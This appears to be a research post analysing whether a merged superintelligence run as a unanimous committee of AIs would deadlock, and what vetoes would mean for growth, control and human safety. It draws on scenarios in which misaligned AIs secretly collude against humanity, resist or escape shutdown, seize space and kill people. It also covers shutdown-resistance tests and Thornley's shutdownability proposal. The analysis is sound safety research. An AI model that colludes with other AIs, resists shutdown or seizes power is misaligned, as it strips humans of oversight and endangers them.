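
The most detailed accounts of a merged superintelligence are fictional, so they can't tell us how often a committee of AIs would deadlock. They do show which kinds of merger informed people imagine and find coherent, and they describe the competition in enough detail to estimate how far a delay would set the merged system back.

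### Consensus-1

In *AI 2027*, an American company and a Chinese one each build a superintelligence, called Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. Neither AI has the goals its makers intended, and the two AIs' goals differ. In the ending where the two countries keep racing, the AIs secretly agree to support each other against humanity. In 2029 they propose a peace deal under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Both governments believe Consensus-1 will want their countries to flourish, but it "inherits the distorted values of both parents, and has no rival".

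Consensus-1 acts decisively. By early 2030 its factories cover large parts of the ocean, and they then spread over prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It waits long enough before attacking that most people conclude it is safe. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the wait to caution, because gathering more power first improves its chance of winning. Its factories keep spreading during the wait, which suggests that it is not deadlocked.

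Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say whether Consensus-1 is a single maximiser or a committee, but they offer two designs for such a successor in a side box. It could pursue a compromise between the two parties' interests, which sounds like Dai's merger by weighted sum, or it could be an agent that must always obey a treaty. A treaty settles some disputes in advance, and the agent can apply it without further consent. Neither design gives the parties a veto over each action, so the speed of Consensus-1 is little evidence of how fast a unanimous committee would be.

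In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that the Chinese side also has a place in the final "utopia" and may have somewhat different goals. They left out the details because these didn't seem important, but they are the main question for anyone worried about deadlock.

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds it implausible that the AIs would cooperate and merge, because one is much more powerful than the other and negotiation would involve friction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* supports the view that well-informed rivals should always prefer a deal to a fight, with shares that roughly match each side's chance of winning. An imbalance of power would then give the weaker AI a smaller share but wouldn't prevent a deal. Friction is a better objection, because the argument for a deal assumes that each side knows how strong the other is.

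Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises to inform the scenario, but they compare predicting the strategy of such AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

### Dividing space instead of governing it together

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has three AIs. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States. Deep-2 runs much of China's AI research and secretly has goals of its own. Agent-4 escaped after the American government ordered its shutdown. Deep-2 and Agent-4 have built up enough weapons to threaten a devastating war, but they offer a deal. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 can also do as it likes with Earth, since the other two care little about it.

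The three AIs then design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and this secret division of space. Each party decides alone within its own share, so Deep-2 can turn one of its planets into laboratories without anyone else's consent. The land committee could likewise give each member its own tract.

The other ending of *AI 2027*, in which the American company slows down to make its AI safe, has a similar division between two AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine them bargaining "with brutal efficiency" and splitting space according to power. The Chinese AI agrees to let the American one overthrow China's government for an extra few percent of space. This side payment works because the two AIs value Earth and space so differently. The telescope and forest members would find it harder to divide a single tract that both wanted.

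Someone also has to enforce the division. In the later scenario, making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power so that nobody can cheat. An agreement that avoids deadlock later can therefore cause a long delay at the start.

Separate owners may also neglect things they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each does best by spending on private projects, but all would be better off if everyone contributed to these shared goods. Suppose two members each control 100 units of resources. A unit spent on a private project is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the other member, while a unit spent on a shared project is worth 0.6 to each. Acting alone, they spend everything on private projects and get 100 each.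 If both spent everything on the shared project, they would get 120 each.

They again need a joint agreement to reach 120. But without one, each still has the 100 from its own share, whereas a deadlocked committee might leave all 200 units idle.

These scenarios are weak evidence that real AIs would choose to divide resources. The later scenario borrowed Consensus-1 from the earlier one, *AI 2027*. The later scenario's writer first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The writer was surprised to end up so close to *AI 2027* and wasn't sure whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

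### How a small delay adds up

Suppose a unanimous committee has to compete with a rival that has a single goal. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that an economy of robots run by superintelligence might at first double in size about once a year. If the rival's economy doubles every 12 months, and the committee's would too except that deadlocks stop its growth for a fifth of the time, the committee's economy will double every 15 months. From equal starts, the rival's economy will be 32 times its original size after five years and the committee's 16 times. After ten years, the rival's economy will be four times as large as the committee's.

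However, the committee might start out larger because it came from a merger. If two AIs of equal size merged and their rival was the size of one of them, the rival would need five years just to catch up.

The effect of a single deadlock depends on the kind of growth. If two equal economies double every year and the committee's economy pauses once for a year, it will stay at half its rival's size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because AI lets it turn output into more workers. A single pause then leaves the committee further and further behind. In the following example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and both economies start at size 1.

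| Years since the start | Rival | Committee that paused for the first year | Rival's size relative to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 10 | 5.0 | 2 times |
| 9.9 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 times |

No economy could follow this curve for long, since it reaches infinity in year 10. Once the rival reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the committee could catch up. But Forethought points out that a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever claimed the rest would be far ahead. A deadlock just before such a race could harm the committee much more than a longer one afterwards.

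Forethought's argument is tentative, and most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. The most convincing objection to the argument is that those who fall behind can copy the leader's technology. A country would struggle to prevent this, because its companies compete to sell what they have invented. A rival AI with one goal might find it easier to keep its inventions to itself.

Such a rival might also manage a large economy better. In human companies, the cost of coordinating staff grows faster than their number, which limits the companies' size. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argued that copies of one AI could avoid much of this cost and so take over much larger parts of the economy. A committee could also run copies of a single AI, but its members would first have to agree on what those copies should do.

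### When a veto would slow growth

A slow committee loses a competition only if it has a rival. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has none because it replaces the leading AIs on both sides. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that starting to settle space a few years later would lose only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe. An AI without rivals can therefore deadlock for years and lose little, as long as it settles its disputes eventually.

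A merger that leaves out one strong AI is riskier. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo argued that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will gain enormous economic and military advantages. A merged AI might protect itself by getting its rivals to accept a limit on growth. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Consensus-1 enforces a "speed limit" on AI development. If such a limit held everyone to the same growth rate, a committee that could match that rate would lose nothing by being unable to exceed it.

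The length of a deadlock also depends on how fast the members think. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person. At that speed, the EU's sales-tax proposal, which took 3,626 days, would have taken about 18. If economies doubled every year, a committee that lost 18 days of growth each year would be 27 times its original size after five years, while a rival that lost none would be 32 times its original size. But if economies doubled every three weeks, a single 18-day pause would leave the committee at just over half its rival's size.

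The committee might not have to pause, because factories take time to build and the members can argue about the next one while machines finish the current one. If a factory takes three months to build, the members have the equivalent of 50 years to discuss the next.

Fast thinking helps much less against a rival that thinks just as fast. In a cyberattack, where neither side has to wait for construction, an argument lasting one minute might be too long. Speed also doesn't resolve a deadlock that comes from fear of the other member's future vetoes.

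### Shared needs and opposed goals

Energy, computing power and security are useful for almost any goal, so members that want opposite things may still agree to acquire them. The telescope member and the forest member both benefit from more land, even if they expect to deadlock over how to use it. An idle tract is worth 10 to each. If a tract held by a rival is worth nothing to either, both will vote to claim it before the rival does, so a later deadlock over its use will not have lost them the competition for it.

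*AI 2027* describes many conflicting drives within a single AI, Agent-4, which builds Agent-5. Agent-4 can't tell which of these drives are its real goals. It mostly postpones the question by designing Agent-5 to gather resources and remove threats, so that it can work out the details later.

The AI Futures Project's scenario also includes a partnership that is closer to a committee than either version of Consensus-1 is. Before the division of space, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI form a joint network of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, and each depends on the other. The network is far more capable than the Chinese AI was alone, and the two AIs remain allies after China freezes its copies of Agent-4. Their goals differ, but neither can seize power alone and both would probably end up powerless if the United States won, so they have a common interest only until that threat ends.

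Members might still disagree about growth itself. One reason is that expansion can destroy something a member values. Consensus-1 covers the prairies with solar panels, which conflicts with neither parent's goals, but a member that valued forests would have vetoed it. Another reason is that resources may be worthless until the members agree on how to use them, in which case a member that expected permanent deadlock would have no reason to help acquire more. The members could solve this second problem by agreeing on how to divide new land before they claim any.

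Committee members may also disagree about risk. Suppose a plan has an even chance of tripling the committee's resources or losing them all. A member that values each unit equally will accept, because the average result is 1.5 times what the committee has. A member that values each extra unit less than the one before may refuse. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are willing to risk destruction for a chance to control the world, while Elara-3 would rather have a smaller share for certain. A committee of all three would veto many gambles that a bolder rival would take. The rival might win by taking them, but it might also destroy itself.

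Finally, growth requires an agent to reinvest what it has instead of using it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake, even if people learn to build AIs that do what they want. If the forest member insists on planting trees now and this uses up a fifth of what the committee would have reinvested, the committee will double every 15 months instead of every 12. It will then fall behind as in the earlier example, but the veto may not be the cause, because a weighted-sum agent that cared enough about forests today would plant the same trees.

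### Handing over routine decisions

The members could avoid voting on every decision by building a manager, a separate program with authority to run mines, repair machines and supply power within agreed limits. They would then vote only on changes to those limits and on disputed uses of land. The growth lost to deadlock would depend on how much of the economy was in dispute, not on how often the members disagreed. If disputed projects would have provided 5% of the growth, a complete deadlock over them would leave the committee's economy at 27 times its original size after five years, about the same as losing 18 days of growth a year.

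The committee would have to trust the manager, which might be difficult. Gatlen argues that advanced AIs may fear that a successor won't share their goals, and the members have a similar reason to worry about a powerful manager. If the manager gradually starts to favour telescopes and replacing it requires unanimous consent, the telescope member can keep it in place. If either member can suspend the manager alone, both have less to fear from such a change, but each can threaten to stop the whole economy.

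The founders could let either member suspend only the part of the manager's work that it objects to. The rest would continue while the members argued. This would work well for separate mines or factories, but less well for a shared power grid, where stopping one part could shut down the others.

### Outsiders who know about the veto

A rival that knows about the veto could try to exploit it, much as Poland-Lithuania's neighbours paid deputies to block reforms. Suppose the rival starts taking timber from the committee's forest, so that the forest member loses 6 and the telescope member loses nothing. The rival offers the telescope member 2 to veto any defence. The forest member could offer 3 to let the defence go ahead, and the rival and the forest member would then bid against each other. If the timber is worth more than 6 to the rival, it can outbid the forest member. Even if the forest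 member wins, it has to pay the telescope member, and the rival can repeat the threat elsewhere.

The committee could prevent this by making defence the default, so that its machines resist an attack unless both members agree to stop. The telescope member could then no longer demand something in return for agreeing to defence. But either member could keep a war going after the other wanted peace, and a rival might provoke a war that one member would refuse to end.

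A known veto can also protect the committee. A rival that demands half the committee's land must offer terms that both members will accept, so persuading just one gains it nothing. If each member would rather fight than give up its own favourite tract, the rival may decide the demand isn't worth making. But if the rival can't back down either, the members may end up at war because they couldn't agree on which land to give up, even though both would have given up some to avoid it.

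## Does a veto make a merged superintelligence safer or more predictable?

Slow decisions may hurt a merged AI in competition, but they could suit the people who live alongside it. If one member cared about people, it could block any action it expected to leave them worse off than the default, however much the other members gained.

### A member that guards the off switch

A reader of *Why Subagents?*, the post in which Wentworth first defended committees with vetoes, suggested using a committee member with a veto to keep an AI under control. The reader doubted that an AI would stay safe just because it was unsure of its goals and asked people about them. A powerful enough AI might take people's brains apart to work out their answers, and never let them correct it. A committee seemed to avoid this problem, because one member could veto every plan that would stop people from reaching the off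 switch.

Wentworth replied that this member would be a utility maximiser too, so its designers would still need to know how to write the goal of leaving the off switch alone. That goal is hard to define because, as Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, an AI can avoid shutdown by satisfying its user without resisting shutdown, but avoiding it by manipulating the user counts as resistance.

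A small error in the goal could make the veto useless. Suppose the member wants the switch to work as much of the time as possible, and the switch is old and works 90% of the time. The other members offer to raise this to 99% if they may disable the switch for 5% of the year. It would then work about 94% of the time overall, so the member accepts. The others can then disable it when people most want to use it.

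How much such a member helps also depends on what the AI does by default when people ask it to stop. If it stops unless all its members agree to resist, one cooperative member is enough to stop it, but if it keeps running until they all agree to stop, one uncooperative member can keep it going.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work to measure how often seven current models ignored them. The models could check whether a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. On the tasks with the most failures, the rate was 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B and 8.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If two committee members independently ignored requests at those rates, a request would succeed 99% of the time when either member could stop the AI, and 81% of the time when both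 had to agree.

Letting either member stop the AI would also make it easier for an impostor to do so. In runs where the models couldn't check who had sent a request, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in files, while Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. These tests are weak evidence of how a superintelligence with strong reasons to keep running would behave, because the models were only responding to a recording and had no real means of resisting.

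### People without a vote

A merged AI might have no member that cares about people. In this invented example, X and Y are the only members, and the numbers are gains and losses compared with the default.

| Proposal | X | Y | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build factories over farmland | +3 | +2 | −100 | Passes |
| Use X's computers for Y's aims | −2 | +4 | 0 | X vetoes |
| Restore human oversight | −5 | −5 | +50 | Both veto |

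The veto protects X and Y from each other, but neither has a reason to block the factories. The veto also stops people from regaining control, even though they would gain far more from this than X and Y would lose. In Ali's games, no plan that took points from a group passed under unanimity, but every group had a representative.

Deals between the members can make outsiders worse off. X would veto handing over its computers, but a package that also included the factories would give X a gain of 1 and Y a gain of 6. People would lose their farmland to secure X's consent. The rival AIs in *AI 2027* likewise make a peace deal that leaves humanity worse off.

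If people had their own member on the committee, it would veto the factories and the package, but it couldn't restore oversight unless it had something to offer X and Y in return. A weighted-sum agent that gave X and Y equal weights would reject the factories only if people had more than about 2.4% of the total weight. If they had more than about 9%, it would also restore oversight. People would therefore do better with a veto if their weight would otherwise be tiny, and with a weighted sum if they could get a reasonable share.

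People would also need their veto before the harm began. Once the factories were running, removing them would give people 100 but take 3 from X and 2 from Y, so X and Y would block it. If the default is to continue the current plan, a deadlock leaves the factories in place.

### An AI with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on how long the AI runs before it stops, which is much easier to measure, instead of a definition of resistance. Thornley calls each possible life of an AI a trajectory. The AI should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, such as preferring one with more paperclips to one with fewer, but no preference between trajectories of different lengths. The proposal is a backup in case developers fail to give the AI good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

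An AI with a gap in its preferences between a long life and a short one still prefers neither when the long life includes one extra paperclip. Exact indifference wouldn't be enough, because that paperclip would make the AI prefer the long life and perhaps resist shutdown.

In Thornley's main example, an AI cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of running for a second period, in which it would make two. Resisting raises that chance to 90% but uses the effort it needed to make the first paperclip.

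| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An AI that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's AI compares resisting shutdown with allowing it, separately for each of the two possible stopping times. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, so the AI allows it.

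Thornley proves that such an AI never sacrifices anything to change how long it is likely to run. The proof assumes that an agent won't sacrifice anything to shift the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. For example, someone who likes all the ice cream flavours on a wheel equally won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

The AI in the paperclip example acts like a unanimous committee with one member for each possible stopping time. Each member cares only about what happens if the AI stops at that time, so none of them gains from changing when it stops. In a committee of rivals, however, the telescope and forest members would both usually achieve more if their AI kept running, so they could agree to resist shutdown.

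When it has no preference between options, a committee keeps the status quo, but Thornley's AI chooses at random, partly because some choices have no obvious status quo. Thornley also adds conditions that prevent deadlock between stopping times. Suppose an AI can add $1 to its user's account now, or $3 later if it is still running. Adding $1 now is better if the AI stops early, and waiting is better if it stops late. Under the extra conditions, the AI adds up the results for the two stopping times, which is closer to a weighted sum than to a veto. Adding the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the AI waits.

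According to *Why Not Subagents?*, any safety proposal that relies on incomplete preferences must overcome the pressure to complete them, though Thornley denies that an AI has to complete its preferences.

Thornley also discusses cases that the proof doesn't cover. An AI might block shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the only off button, so people should have several ways to stop it. An AI might also treat its survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose it would expect to make ten paperclips later if it resisted shutdown successfully, instead of two. Resisting would then be better if it shut down late and worse if it shut down early. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the AI would make only a feeble attempt. In Thornley's example, this raises its chance of running longer from 10% to only 10.01%.

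### Tests of Thornley's proposal

The training method gives an AI less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. Its best strategy is then to choose the length at random. Suppose an AI has picked the longer of two trajectories four times in a row. With the settings in one experiment, picking it a fifth time would multiply the reward by 0.81, while picking the shorter one would multiply it by 1.23.

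Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple programs that collected coins in a small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. On a scale where 1 means choosing early and delayed shutdown equally often, the networks scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. They also scored 11% or 18% higher than conventionally trained networks at collecting the coins available before the shutdown time they had chosen.

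A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested two small language models trained on choices between fixed trajectories. Some test questions let the models make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for each possible stopping time, a kind of choice that was not in their training.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
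| Average probability of choosing the longer trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training worked well on the kind of choice it covered and partly carried over to the new kind. In theory, though, the models should never have given anything up to delay shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying would have improved its score for every stopping time, so it may have learned a cruder rule than the researchers intended. The tests used written multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a situation where an AI could stop people from switching it off.

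Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method makes AIs less useful. If pressing the button in a grid gave the AI time to collect a thousand more coins, an AI with no preference about length would still press it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues' measure doesn't count this loss, because it compares what the AI collected only with what it could have collected in the time it chose. They acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley replies that an AI in the real world would seldom face such choices, because almost any action leaves some chance of stopping at any time. It could still make long-term investments, as in the example with the user's account. But it would have little reason to spend anything on keeping itself running, even when its users wanted it to.

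Thorstad also doubts that the method is needed. An AI that cares even a little about what people want should take an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on would be harmful. In a committee, one such member could veto any resistance, if the AI stopped by default.

Thornley's safeguard might not carry over to a merged AI. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges in its discussion section that the method may not prevent an AI from creating other agents that resist shutdown. Exact copies would share the AI's lack of preference about stopping, but a successor built jointly with a rival wouldn't be a copy. The designers would have to give the successor the same property, and the rival might object.

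### Could disagreement between AIs protect people?

In the self-published *The Many Kings Problem* (2026), Yooin Song argues that people may survive because AI factions can't agree to remove them. Song thinks AIs with different designs will disagree about who has the final say and what counts as a good reason, and that greater intelligence will only make their arguments more elaborate.

Song cites a theorem by Christian List and Philip Pettit about groups that vote on connected claims. Suppose two of three AIs think they need some farmland, and two think they may take whatever they need, but only one holds both views. A majority then accepts each reason for taking the land, but a majority also rejects taking it. Song also expects competition to keep factions apart, because a faction that refuses to reconsider its principles is harder to pressure in negotiations. People might then be useful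 as outside judges, though not in disputes that AIs had to settle faster than people could react.

Song's argument assumes that AIs must agree before any of them harms people. Separate factions don't have vetoes over one another, so one could act alone unless the others were able and willing to stop it. The argument is more plausible for a merged AI whose members have vetoes. Even then, members can agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it or on who has final authority. For example, they could agree to build factories over farmland without ever deciding what should happen to people.

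Song also acknowledges that a merger could end the disagreement. One AI could absorb a rival by combining their weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, or by training itself to imitate the rival. This could take far fewer resources than defeating the rival, and Song thinks it is a serious possibility while a few companies control most advanced AI. In Song's view, present conditions don't favour the lasting balance between factions that would protect people. A merger with vetoes would preserve some of the disagreement, but only while the members kept their vetoes.

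### What an observer could predict

Someone who knew the members' goals and the default could predict many of the changes a committee would block. Predicting whether a good plan will pass is harder, because members may hold out for a better one, as many of Sarker's agents did.

Knowing what a committee will block may help very little in predicting what it will do. Suppose the land committee controls ten tracts and can cover almost all of each with either telescopes or trees, which gives 1,024 possible plans. Each member has the same utilities as before, added up across tracts. Both members would prefer 912 of these plans to leaving all the land idle. At least one member would veto 67, and the remaining 45 would benefit the forest member and make no difference to the telescope member.

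An observer who knew both members' utilities exactly could therefore rule out only 67 plans. This would be almost no help to someone living on one of the tracts, because exactly half of the 912 plans put telescopes there. By contrast, a weighted-sum agent with known equal weights would put telescopes almost everywhere on all ten tracts. Its behaviour would be easier to predict, but the forest member would be much worse off.

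The committee's choice might depend on who proposed a plan first or who was better at holding out. Changing the voting rule wouldn't necessarily make the outcome more predictable, because the members would have to bargain over the new rule too. An observer might be confident that the members would make a deal without knowing whether it would favour telescopes or trees.

The length of a deadlock is also hard to predict. If two members' interests are so nearly opposed that only about one random proposal in 44 benefits both, there is about a 10% chance that one of the first five proposals will pass and about a 10% chance that none of the first 100 will. In practice, the timing would also depend on when a member thought of a suitable package.

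A long period of inaction is therefore weak evidence that a merged AI will remain harmless. Its members might still be looking for a deal, and once they found one they could act quickly. The EU took nine days to put its freeze on Russian assets beyond the reach of a single veto, which would be about an hour for an AI that thought 200 times as fast as people.
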